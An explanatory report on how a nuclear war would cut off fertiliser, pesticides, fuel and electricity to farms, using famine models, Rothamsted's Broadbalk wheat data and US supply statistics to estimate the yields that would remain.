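# Farming without industry after a nuclear war: fertiliser, pesticides, seed, fuel, tractor software and the yields that would remain

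## What would a nuclear war take away from farms?

A farm input is anything a farmer brings on to the land to grow a crop. Fertiliser replaces the nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium that each harvest removes. Pesticides kill weeds, insects and fungi that would otherwise reduce the harvest. Seed carries the traits that breeders have selected, especially high yield, and many farmers buy new seed every season. Fuel runs tractors, harvesters, grain dryers and many irrigation pumps, and the machines let a few people work land that once needed a whole village. Many newer machines also depend on software that the manufacturer controls.

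As Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, most people in farming societies before the twentieth century worked to produce food. Machinery, artificial fertiliser and pesticides, all produced with fossil energy, allowed populations to grow while the share of people working the land shrank. Reliance on inputs still varies widely. A maize grower in Iowa buys nearly everything that goes on the field, while many African smallholders buy very little.

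Scientists have studied hunger after a nuclear war since at least the 1980s, when SCOPE's *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, an international assessment of 15 countries, concluded that food problems could become the largest single cause of death. Most modelling since then has dealt with the climate. Moersdorf and colleagues found only exploratory research on what happens to farms when industry and trade fail.

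### How a war reaches the harvest

A nuclear war can shrink harvests by destroying the industry that makes farm inputs or leaving it without electricity, by cutting the trade that delivers those inputs, and by darkening the sky.

Direct destruction would cause the smaller part of the damage to industry. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure. Using historical evidence of how the loss of some plants affects their suppliers and customers, they estimated that world industrial output could fall by 25%. The 25% figure is rough because it is extrapolated from past local losses. It is also an average for all industry, and fertiliser plants could do better or worse depending on how close they are to targets and whether they still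 get gas and electricity.

A country can lose its farm inputs even if none of its factories are destroyed, because a few large exporters dominate world trade in fertiliser, as they do in grain. If an importing country's suppliers are at war, ban exports to protect their own farmers, or cannot find ships, its stocks will run out and not be replaced. Much smaller disruptions already affect prices. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) gives the example of attacks on freighters in the Red Sea, a busy route for fertiliser. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a severe loss of sunlight would also cut food imports by 50–100% in many countries.

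Nuclear winter needs no trade link at all. Burning cities can produce firestorms, and a strong enough fire lifts soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. It can stay there for years and spread around the globe, blocking sunlight, cooling the land and weakening rainfall. Researchers measure the severity by the mass of soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The worst of the cooling need not fall on the countries that fought. When Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated a war between India and Pakistan that produced 27 Tg of soot, calories from the main crops and sea fish fell by 30–86% in China, Russia, the United States, France, North Korea and the United Kingdom. In India and Pakistan themselves the climate took less than 10%, since crops there grow further from the limit of cold they can bear. (Blast, fallout and ruined infrastructure, which those figures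 leave out, would hit the two combatants much harder.)

These causes combine differently from place to place, so four situations need separate treatment. A combatant country loses refineries, ports, factories and farm workers along with its imports. A non-combatant country that imports its farm inputs still has a working grid, roads and a government that can ration stocks, but it receives few new supplies. A worldwide loss of electricity, which Moersdorf and colleagues call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, stops most industry everywhere for a year or more. Nuclear winter can accompany any of these, so that farmers who have lost their fertiliser and diesel must also cope with cold and dim light. Estimates for one situation do not transfer well to another. For example, a model for a world without electricity will probably underestimate yields in an importing country whose power stations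 still run.

### Electromagnetic pulse and the grid

Nuclear war could cut off electricity worldwide, mainly through electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions. Moersdorf and colleagues list three other possible causes: solar storms, coordinated cyber-attacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work at power plants.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere does no immediate harm to people below, but its gamma rays knock electrons out of molecules in the upper air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, which makes them radiate an intense electromagnetic pulse that reaches a huge area of ground almost at once. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) gives a minimum height of about 30 kilometres for this effect. A single burst, if high and powerful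 enough, could cover the whole contiguous United States. The early pulse, E1, can disturb electronics directly. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with US utilities, it can also enter cables and send a surge into connected equipment.

A slower component, E3, follows. The fireball distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives low-frequency currents along transmission lines and into large transformers. This extra current saturates the transformers' iron cores with magnetic flux for part of every cycle, which makes the transformers draw more reactive power from the grid, overheat in places and send out distorted current. According to EPRI, the consequences range from voltage collapse to overheated transformers. The difference matters greatly to farms because engineers can restart a collapsed grid in days or weeks if the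 equipment has survived, but they cannot restart a burnt-out transformer.

The number of transformers that would burn out is disputed. EPRI's first study, summarised by GlobalSpec, simulated a 1.4-megaton weapon exploding 400 kilometres above the ground and found between 3 and 14 transformers at risk of heat damage, a very small number for a grid the size of America's. Its fuller study in 2019 allowed for damaged electronics and a regional voltage collapse but did not support a national blackout lasting months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. Participants in a defence working group objected, and the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that a government relying on EPRI's methods and conclusions would fail to protect the grid. EPRI's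 own staff told the EPRI Journal, in *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, that they had examined only the transmission system, whereas a pulse "would hit everything", which would include power stations and the electronics in tractors.

Neither side studied the whole world. A blackout on every continent would take many bursts, some over countries not in the war, and it is hard to see why a combatant would use warheads that way. The worldwide loss of electricity is therefore better treated as an extreme case than as the expected result of a nuclear war. A long blackout across one or two combatant countries is easier to imagine, and those countries may make the fertiliser that other countries use.

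Where large transformers did fail, replacement would be slow. Manufacturers build many of them to order for a particular site, and Moersdorf and colleagues give 12–24 months for production. Buyers already wait longer than that in peacetime. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a draft from a council that advises the US president, cites average waits of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, with 80–210 weeks for the large units. Power Magazine reported that by the second quarter of 2025 the average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for the units that connect power stations to the grid. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (May 2026) put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years. Part of the wait is a queue, and a government in an emergency could move its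 orders to the front. It would be harder to secure the electricity, steel and copper that a transformer factory needs, and a way to ship the transformers.

### The famine estimates and what they assume

The best-known estimates of famine after a nuclear war come from Xia and colleagues (2022). *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still cites their range of 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food.

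Researchers put six different amounts of soot into a climate model, then fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat, and the changes in the ocean into a model of sea fisheries. They assumed that other crops would fall by the same percentage as the four in the model. Peak cooling over farmland ranged from 1.5 °C with 5 Tg of soot to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5 °C colder than now in the last Ice Age. With 5 Tg, calories from the four crops fell by 7% on average over the first five years, which would exceed any drop since records began in 1961. They fell by up to 50% with 47 Tg, and by around 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg.

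To estimate how many people the crops could feed, the researchers assumed that households eat all stored food in the first year and that countries stop trading food. In the version below, half the grain that now feeds livestock goes to people. Each country provides 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and the rest get nothing.

| Soot | War assumed | Weapons | Direct deaths | Change in world food calories, year 2 | People without food, end of year 2 |
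|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
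| 150 Tg | US and allies, Russia, China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

In the top row, 255 million people still go without even though the total food supply increases. Redirecting animal feed to people adds more calories than the soot removes, but with trade stopped, the extra food stays in the countries that grew it. Ending food trade would do harm even without soot. The same team estimates that domestic harvests at 2010 levels, with livestock fed as usual, could support only about 95% of the 6.7 billion people in the study. The low end of the range therefore depends heavily on the assumption about trade, and the high end on the soot.

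Xia and colleagues used one climate model and one crop model, with a single run for each case above 5 Tg. Later research on maize at Pennsylvania State University, described in Gizmodo's *Nuclear Winter Would Be Even Worse Than We Thought*, found a similar worst case, a loss of up to 87%. That gives some reassurance about the crop estimates, but the amount of soot is less certain. The National Academies committee named fires and their emissions as one of the most uncertain links in the causal chain, because nobody knows well how much material modern cities hold, how much of it would burn or how high the smoke would rise. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number assumed for the 150 Tg row. Ross (2025) describes scientists as divided in the subtitle of *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

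Xia and colleagues' simulation changes only the weather and keeps farm inputs at their usual levels. They say they did not consider reduced supplies of fuel, fertiliser and infrastructure. Their crop model assumes unlimited irrigation water and does not account for alternative seed. They also leave out deaths that would reduce the farm workforce, and say the effect on pests is unclear. The steady supply of inputs is especially odd because the simulation stops grain trade between countries, yet farmers who depend on imported fertiliser do not run short.

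The model also omits some responses that would increase the food supply. Farmers do not switch to hardier varieties or move crops to warmer regions, and nobody produces food from seaweed, wood sugar or gas-fed bacteria. The published totals could therefore be too high or too low. But accounting for the missing inputs would probably change them considerably, at least for the smaller wars. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that yields would fall by 35–48% once a world without industry had used up its stocks, whereas 5 Tg of soot cuts the main crops by 7%. A country that lost all its inputs could lose several times more food as a result than it would to a mild nuclear winter. With 150 Tg of soot, the nuclear winter would cause the larger loss, because fertiliser does little for a field that is too cold to ripen a crop.

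The US Congress asked for an independent review of this science in 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The review excludes radioactive fallout, and the committee did no modelling of its own. The report discusses farm inputs only briefly. The committee writes that fertiliser, seed and labour could become scarce or impossible to get because of destroyed factories, broken transport routes or government policy, but it does not estimate the size of the effect. The crop losses in the report's table come from an earlier study of a 5 Tg war and, according to a note under the table, do not account for shortages of labour, fuel, fertiliser and seed. The committee recommends better geographic data on food stocks, farm inputs and the capacity to produce them, which suggests that the data needed for a proper estimate are still missing.

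A second official review is under way at the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel of 21 experts. Its mandate covers agriculture and global socioeconomic systems as well as climate and radiation (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The panel first met in September 2025 (The Nation, Thailand, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025). It consulted governments, scientists and civil society groups in New York on 30 April 2026 (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026), and the UN calendar listed further sessions in Geneva for mid-September. Its report is due to go to the General Assembly in 2027.

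## How much of the harvest depends on fertilisers and pesticides?

Nitrogen fertiliser usually raises the harvest more than any other chemical a farmer buys, and its effect fades fastest when supplies stop. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but most crops cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78% of the air. Until the twentieth century, farmers depended on manure, legumes and a few natural deposits, such as guano from Peru and saltpetre from Chile.

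### How factories make fertiliser, and where

Fritz Haber patented a way of making ammonia from air in 1908, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industry. In the Haber–Bosch process, a plant first reacts natural gas with steam to get hydrogen. It then passes the hydrogen, with nitrogen from the air, over an iron catalyst:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Ammonia is made at about 500 °C and 200 bar, or 200 times atmospheric pressure, according to *Towards planetary boundary sustainability of food processing wastewater*. It is 82% nitrogen by weight. Farmers can inject it directly into the soil, but factories convert much of it into fertilisers that are easier to handle. The US Geological Survey's *Nitrogen Statistics and Information* lists urea, ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate among them.

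Natural gas supplies the hydrogen and most of the energy for making ammonia, so even an undamaged plant shuts down if gas runs out or becomes too expensive. In October 2026 European gas rose above €100 per megawatt-hour, and analysts at CRU estimated that about a third of Europe's ammonia production had shut down (Fertilizer International, 2026). A year earlier, a company closed its nitrogen works in Trinidad, which made about 85,000 tons of ammonia a month, because of restricted port access and prolonged poor gas supply. A war could easily cause similar price rises and supply disruptions in a country that was not attacked.

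The Trinidad case comes from the US Geological Survey's annual summary, *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia* (Brioche, 2026), which also gives output by country. The world made ammonia containing about 160 million tonnes of nitrogen in 2025. China made 49 million tonnes of that, India and Russia 15 million each, and the United States 14 million. These four countries, all of which have nuclear weapons, made 58% of the total. *Here's how fertilizer could be produced more sustainably* (World Economic Forum, 2023) lists the largest exporters as Russia, China, Egypt, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

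Many countries make their own fertiliser from imported gas, which leaves them as exposed to a loss of trade as countries that import the fertiliser itself. Rural 21, a magazine on rural development, published an estimate that 1.07 billion people eat food grown with imported fertiliser and another 710 million eat food grown with fertiliser made from imported gas.

The number of ammonia plants that would survive an attack on a country depends on what the attacker targets. *Agricultural Vulnerability in the National Entity Survival Context* (Brown and Kruzic, 1970), a study for the US civil defence office, examined the 100 American ammonia plants of the time. Most of the capacity lay outside the big urban areas. An attack on population centres that hit more than half of all Americans would have destroyed 18% of it, and an attack on manufacturing that removed 70% of industrial output would have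 destroyed 30%. An attacker who deliberately targeted ammonia could have removed 46% of capacity by destroying 20 plants and 79% by destroying 50. The newest plants stood near the gas fields of Louisiana and Texas, where an attack on oil refineries might have hit them by accident.

US ammonia production is more concentrated, and so more vulnerable to attack, than it was in 1970. The country now has only 38 ammonia plants, which make roughly as much as its 100 plants could then, and Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas hold 57% of the capacity. But the plants are probably not the weakest point, because they need gas pipelines, electricity and railways, all of which run through target areas.

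Factories make phosphate fertiliser by treating mined phosphate rock with sulphuric acid to produce phosphoric acid, which they usually combine with ammonia. The common product, diammonium phosphate, therefore needs a mine, a supply of sulphur and an ammonia plant. Most sulphur is a by-product of oil refining and gas processing, so losing refineries would also reduce phosphate fertiliser production. In *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* (May 2026), the World Bank reported that sulphur prices had doubled since January, when the closure of the strait held up shipments from the Gulf.

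The world mined 250 million tonnes of phosphate rock in 2025, including 110 million in China, 36 million in Morocco, 20 million in the United States and 14 million in Russia (Jasinski 2026, *Phosphate Rock*). Morocco also has more than two-thirds of the known reserves and is an unlikely target in a nuclear war. Making phosphate fertiliser requires much simpler chemistry than making ammonia. The English landowner John Bennet Lawes patented a process for making superphosphate with sulphuric acid in 1842, and ran two factories in London. A damaged country with phosphate rock and sulphur could probably make some phosphate fertiliser again long before it could rebuild a high-pressure ammonia plant.

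The third main nutrient, potassium, comes from mined salts called potash. Potash needs no complex chemical processing, but few countries have the mines. Canada, Russia and Belarus are among the big suppliers. The United States added potash and phosphate rock to its list of critical minerals in November 2025, according to USGS's *Potash* (2026).

### How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

The usual estimate is that just under half of the world's people depend on fertilisers for their food. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* puts the number at 3.8 billion. The estimate has two main sources, which use different methods.

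According to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), the Czech-Canadian scientist Vaclav Smil calculated that 85% of the nitrogen in the protein people eat comes from cropland, with the rest from seafood and grazing animals. Fertiliser supplied about half of the nitrogen in the harvested crops. Half of 85% is a little over 40%, so Smil concluded that about 40% of the protein in human diets, and by extension 40% of people, depended on synthetic nitrogen at the end of the twentieth century.

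Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimated how many people depend on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser by comparing actual food production with a scenario without it. They estimated that one hectare of arable land fed 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. They assumed that without additional nitrogen, better seed, machines and methods would have raised productivity by only 20% between 1950 and 2000. On that assumption, the fertiliser fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. The 20% is a judgement, and changing it would change these shares. Modern varieties, irrigation and fertiliser arrived together and each made the others more useful, so their contributions can't be cleanly separated.

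Both calculations describe how people eat now, with a large part of the crop going to livestock and biofuel, so they don't show that half the world would starve if the ammonia plants stopped. Erisman and colleagues describe nitrogen use in Europe and North America as a luxury, because it supports so much meat and dairy. Those regions could lose much of their nitrogen fertiliser before anyone went hungry, provided governments moved the grain from animals to people, but poorer countries have less to give up. The estimates also compare two worlds that each had decades to adjust, whereas after a war the fertiliser could disappear between one sowing and the next.

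### What happens to yields when the fertiliser stops

The best evidence on wheat comes from Broadbalk, a field at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. Lawes and the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert sowed it in autumn 1843, and it has grown wheat every year since. Long strips receive different fertilisers, and one strip has had neither fertiliser nor manure since 1852. *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, by Poulton, Johnston and colleagues, reports the results.

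The table gives average yields in tonnes per hectare for Crusoe, a modern wheat variety, between 2013 and 2018. "Minerals" means phosphorus, potassium and magnesium. The middle column covers the second wheat crop after two years of other crops, and the right-hand column covers wheat grown every year without summer fungicides.

| Applied each year, per hectare | Wheat in rotation, with fungicides | Wheat every year, no summer fungicides |
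|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Minerals only | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Minerals + 48 kg nitrogen | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Minerals + 96 kg nitrogen | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Minerals + 144 kg nitrogen | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Minerals + 192 kg nitrogen | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Minerals + 288 kg nitrogen | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 192 kg nitrogen, no minerals | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 35 tonnes of farmyard manure | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 35 tonnes of manure + 144 kg nitrogen | 10.0 | 5.9 |

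The minerals barely raised the yield without nitrogen. Wheat grown without nitrogen yielded about a tonne, as the unfertilised strip did in the nineteenth century, so modern breeding has raised the yield of such wheat very little. The change to short-strawed varieties in 1968 doubled the yield of wheat that received nitrogen.

The first 48 kilograms of nitrogen added about 2.1 tonnes of grain, or 44 kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrogen. Going from 192 to 288 kilograms added only 1.2 tonnes, or 13 kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrogen. A government with too little fertiliser would therefore get far more food by spreading it thinly over many fields than by giving a few farmers their normal amount. Most farmers with plenty of fertiliser would not spread it this way voluntarily.

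Crop rotation also raises yields. Wheat grown year after year suffers from take-all, a soil fungus that rots the roots, and a two-year break largely clears it. Over 17 years with a variety called Hereward, the first wheat after a break yielded up to 2.6 tonnes more than continuous wheat and needed 38 kilograms less nitrogen to do so. On the strip with no fertiliser at all, average yields since 1970 ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 tonnes for continuous wheat, depending on the variety and the years, and from 1.2 to 2.9 for the first wheat after a break. Rothamsted Research (1991), a visitors' guide, gave typical figures of 1.2 and 2.6. By those typical figures, a break roughly doubles the yield of the next wheat crop, but the field has to spend about two years in five growing something else, or in some of those years nothing, and in a famine the total food from all the years matters more than the yield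 of one crop.

Broadbalk's unfertilised strip is a poor guide to the first year after a war, because it has had more than 170 years to run down. Two other strips are more useful. Until 1967, researchers gave one nitrogen and the other minerals, and swapped the treatments each year. Hardly any benefit from the nitrogen carried over to the following year. Yields averaged 2.1 tonnes in years with nitrogen and 1.0 tonnes in years with minerals, about what land with no fertiliser produced.

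American maize land seems to lose its nitrogen more slowly than the old Broadbalk strips, which received much smaller doses and had a different soil and climate. Brown and Kruzic reported trials in which continuous maize yielded 32% less in the first year without fertiliser and 47% less in the second. In an Indiana experiment they describe, plots that received 168 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare for two years and none in the third yielded 6.5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 10.1 for plots that received the full amount in all three years and 3.5 for plots that received none. About a third of one year's nitrogen seemed to be available to the next crop. A reasonable guess is that land heavily fertilised for decades would lose about a third of its yield in the first harvest without fertiliser and about half in the second. The loss could come sooner in wet places.

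Soil loses nitrogen quickly because crops take up a lot of it and the rest escapes. Soil microbes turn it either into nitrate, which dissolves and drains away with winter rain, or back into gas. Phosphorus lasts longer because it binds to the soil. A crop takes up only 10–30% of the phosphorus in a fertiliser in the first season, and most of the rest remains for later crops. In an Iowa trial, a single dose raised the maize harvest by 18 bushels an acre in the first year and by 15 in the next. Potassium also stays in the soil because its positive charge holds it to negatively charged clay particles. Several Illinois soils lost only 2 to 6 kilograms of it per hectare a year to drainage. Brown and Kruzic concluded that the phosphate and potash already in American soils would be enough for the period immediately after an attack.

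Soil that has received phosphate and potash for decades holds a reserve of both, so on most heavily farmed land the loss that matters in the first few years is nitrogen. The reserve does eventually run out. On Broadbalk, wheat given plenty of nitrogen but no minerals for well over a century yields less than half as much as wheat given both. Sandy and very acid soils also hold potassium badly, and smallholders whose land never had much phosphate have no reserve of it.

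### A nitrogen balance for one hectare of wheat

A rough budget gives an idea of how much wheat a field could grow without synthetic nitrogen. The dry grain on Broadbalk contains 1.4% to 2.6% nitrogen. A tonne of harvested wheat is about 85% dry matter, so at 2% nitrogen it removes 17 kilograms of it from the field. An 8-tonne crop removes 136 kilograms in the grain alone.

Without fertiliser factories, crops would still get nitrogen from decaying organic matter, rain and soil microbes. Brown and Kruzic estimated that these sources together supply less than 40 pounds an acre a year (about 45 kilograms per hectare) in many Corn Belt soils. Ploughing in a good stand of alfalfa or another legume adds about the same amount, because bacteria in legume roots take nitrogen from the air.

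The manure applied to Broadbalk in the early twentieth century contained about 6 kilograms of nitrogen per tonne, so a more ordinary dressing of 10 tonnes per hectare would supply about 63 kilograms. *How can we possibly resolve the planet's nitrogen dilemma?* gives the nitrogen in human waste as 13–14 grams per person per day, or nearly 5 kilograms a year. If each hectare of arable land feeds 4.3 people, as Erisman and colleagues estimate, returning all their waste to it would supply 21 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare each year.

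Only part of this nitrogen ends up in grain. According to *Self-fertilizing crops*, harvested crops take up about 35% of synthetic nitrogen worldwide. A modelling study suggested that crops took up about 50% of the nitrogen that fell on Broadbalk from the air. The last column uses both percentages.

| Source | Nitrogen, kg per hectare | Wheat it could support, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Soil, rain and microbes | 45 | 0.9–1.3 |
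| Legume ploughed in the year before | 45 | 0.9–1.3 |
| 10 tonnes of manure | 63 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Human waste from 4.3 people | 21 | 0.4–0.6 |
| All four | 174 | 3.6–5.1 |

The first row agrees well with the roughly one tonne of wheat that Broadbalk yields without fertiliser. For the other rows, the lower end of the range is probably more accurate, since 35 tonnes of manure, containing about 220 kilograms of nitrogen, produces only 5 or 6 tonnes of wheat there, even after more than a century of annual applications. Crops short of nitrogen do produce more grain from each kilogram of it. If the grain contained 1.4% nitrogen instead of 2%, the same supply would produce about 40% more grain, though each loaf would contain less protein.

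Few farmers could use all four sources at once. On these figures, ploughing in a legume adds little grain overall. The legume occupies the field for a year and supplies about as much nitrogen as the soil would have given a wheat crop in its place, so the farmer gets one larger harvest instead of two smaller ones. Legumes are more useful if they can grow between two cereal crops, if people eat the beans, or if the field needed a year without wheat anyway to control disease. As food crops, however, legumes in late nineteenth-century western Europe yielded less than half as much as the staple cereals, according to Our World in Data.

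Manure is scarcer than it looks because its nitrogen comes from animal feed, and much of that nitrogen now comes from fertiliser factories. If a country slaughtered its pigs and poultry so that people could eat the grain, as the more hopeful famine scenarios assume, it would also lose most of that manure within a year.

Human waste is the most neglected of the four. Eight billion people excrete about 40 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, roughly a third as much as the 115 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen that farmers apply. But much of it would escape as ammonia gas before it reached a crop, untreated sewage spreads disease, and a city without diesel has no easy way to move the waste to the fields. Human waste could be most useful to gardens and farms on the edge of towns.

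Without the legume, soil, manure and human waste would support a yield of 2.7–3.8 tonnes per hectare, falling to about 1.4–1.9 without the manure as well. These are severe losses from an 8-tonne crop. They are worse than the first-year drop in the American maize trials because the budget is for a field that has already used up what past fertiliser left behind.

### What pesticides save

Without pesticides, pests would take a larger share of the world's crops than they do now, but how much larger would depend on what farmers used instead. Erich-Christian Oerke's *Crop Losses to Pests* (2006) gives the standard global estimates. Oerke estimated that with no crop protection of any kind, weeds, animals and diseases would take about half of the wheat that fields could otherwise produce and more than 80% of the cotton. With the protection farmers were then using, these pests still took 26–29% of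 wheat, soybean and cotton, 31% of maize, 37% of rice and 40% of potatoes. Giving up all protection would therefore cut the wheat harvest from a little over 70% of its potential to about 50%, a fall of roughly 30%. Across the crops he studied, weeds caused the largest potential loss, at 34%, compared with 18% for animal pests and 16% for diseases.

The Weed Science Society of America found even larger effects in North America. It gathered results from herbicide trials between 2007 and 2013 and compared plots without weed control with plots kept almost free of weeds. Uncontrolled weeds cut maize and soybean yields by about half.

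Both estimates are upper limits on the crop that would be lost to weeds without herbicides, because farmers could still control weeds in other ways. Oerke's worst case removes hoeing, ploughing and crop rotation along with the chemicals, and nobody had weeded the plots that did badly in the American trials. The estimates are useful mainly as a measure of the work that people would have to do by hand or with a cultivator.

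Broadbalk gives a better idea of that work, because its managers had to control weeds without herbicides for more than a century. At first large groups of men hoed the field by hand, but weeds were already troublesome by the 1890s. Many of the farm workers who left for the First World War did not come back, and others moved to the towns for better wages. By the 1920s, with too few workers left to hoe, the weeds had become so thick that yields fell markedly on every strip, however well fertilised.

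The remedy was to leave land unsown. From 1926 the researchers divided the field into five sections and kept some of them bare for two years, ploughing and cultivating to kill the weed seedlings. From 1931 they left one section in five bare each year. Herbicides replaced this system on most of the field from 1964, according to Rothamsted Research (2018), so it no longer needed a gang of labourers or a fifth of the land left bare. A country that had to go back to the old method would lose the harvest from that fifth each year, in addition to any losses to weeds on the rest.

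One section of Broadbalk has never had herbicides. Rothamsted Research's *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment* (2024) reports about 50 weed species there, with black-grass and poppy the most common on most plots. The researchers often leave the section fallow and plough it several times during the year to kill the weeds. Poulton and colleagues write that this has had little effect on the amount of weed seed in the soil, and the weeds still severely reduce the wheat yield each year.

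Because of that store of seed, the seed bank, a year without weed control makes the next one harder. Weeds that survive the summer drop their seed among the stubble. Some of it sprouts the following spring, and the rest lies dormant and comes up over many years, whenever ploughing brings it near the surface. Farmers who missed one season of weeding, perhaps because they had fled or had no fuel, would return to a weedier field that took more labour to clear. A field abandoned altogether deteriorates quickly. In 1882 Lawes and Gilbert fenced off one end of Broadbalk with the wheat still on it, and after four years they could barely recognise the few plants that remained.

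Modern fields would also be hard to weed by hand or machine. Brown and Kruzic noted that herbicides let American farmers plant maize in narrower rows, which suits heavy fertiliser use but leaves less room for a cultivator. Farmers could return to wider rows the next year, but they would have fewer plants and a lower yield. Each pass with a cultivator would also need fuel or animals, which would both be scarce.

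Losing fungicides would do little further harm to crops already short of nutrients. On Broadbalk, fungicides made little or no difference where a shortage of nitrogen or phosphorus limited growth, and they helped most where nutrients were plentiful. Before the researchers began spraying in summer, powdery mildew was worst on the plots with the most nitrogen. Wheat without summer fungicides yielded as much as the other wheat when neither received nitrogen, but almost 3 tonnes less when both received 288 kilograms, although part of that difference came from growing wheat every year.

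Adding the loss from missing fungicide to the loss from missing fertiliser would therefore overstate the combined loss. This does not apply to weeds, which compete with the crop for whatever nitrogen there is. Insects probably fall somewhere in between, and their effect varies widely by crop and region.

### One factory for glyphosate

The most widely used herbicide, glyphosate, has a fragile supply chain. Manufacturers make it from elemental phosphorus, which they get by heating phosphate rock with coke and silica in an electric furnace. According to SunSirs, a Chinese commodity-data company, each ton of phosphorus takes 13,000–15,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make, and most of the capacity is now in China. This industry is separate from phosphate fertiliser production. More than 95% of the phosphate rock mined in the United States is made into phosphoric acid, and the rest into elemental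 phosphorus.

On 18 February 2026 President Trump signed an order to protect supplies of elemental phosphorus and glyphosate under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14387* (2026) states that the United States has a single producer of elemental phosphorus and glyphosate, which cannot meet national demand, and that the country imports more than 6,000 tonnes of elemental phosphorus a year. The order lets the Agriculture Secretary put certain contracts ahead of others and allocate materials, services and factories. Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026) reported that the Agriculture Department could direct production and control distribution if necessary, and that companies that comply receive legal immunity.

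In an emergency, those powers could help officials send scarce herbicide to the farms that needed it most. But the order doesn't provide for a second factory or a reserve. It also bars the Secretary from making any rule that would endanger a domestic producer's survival, which suggests that protecting the existing company was a large part of the purpose. Trump found that a loss of glyphosate would "critically jeopardize agricultural productivity" but gave no estimate of how much food would be lost.

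Where some of the grid survives, electricity need not prevent domestic production. Based on SunSirs' figures, making all 6,000 tonnes of phosphorus would take about 10 megawatts of continuous power for a year, a very small part of a power station's output. Building the furnaces and the chemical plant that turns phosphorus into herbicide would take much longer than supplying that power. Other herbicides exist, but according to the order none is a one-for-one replacement, and many also depend on imported ingredients.

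### Stocks and substitutes

Governments could prepare by storing fertiliser, but the United States government stockpiles neither nitrogen nor phosphate. Brioche lists no government stockpile of ammonia, and producers held 440,000 tonnes of nitrogen at the end of 2025, about 11 days' supply at the annual use of 15 million tonnes. Jasinski puts producers' stocks of phosphate rock at 8.4 million tonnes and annual use at 21 million. Those stocks would last nearly five months, but the rock is of little use without acid to treat it.

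These numbers leave out fertiliser that merchants and farmers already hold, which can be most of what they need for a season if spring is near. In 2026 the World Bank said prices had risen less than in 2022 partly because growers in the Northern Hemisphere had already bought much of their supply. A war in March might therefore still allow one more normal sowing, but in July stocks would be lower and farmers would need new deliveries before the following spring.

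Even a reserve holding part of a year's nitrogen supply would be valuable. On Broadbalk, a quarter of a normal dose, 48 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare instead of 192, raised the yield from 14% of the fully fertilised crop to 44%. On richer soil, the proportional gain would be smaller in the first year, because some nitrogen is left over, and larger afterwards. At the average American ammonia price for 2025, all the nitrogen that US farmers use in a year would cost about $8 billion, and a quarter of it about $2 billion. Storage would cost extra. Ammonia needs refrigerated or pressurised tanks, but urea is a solid and keeps in a dry shed.

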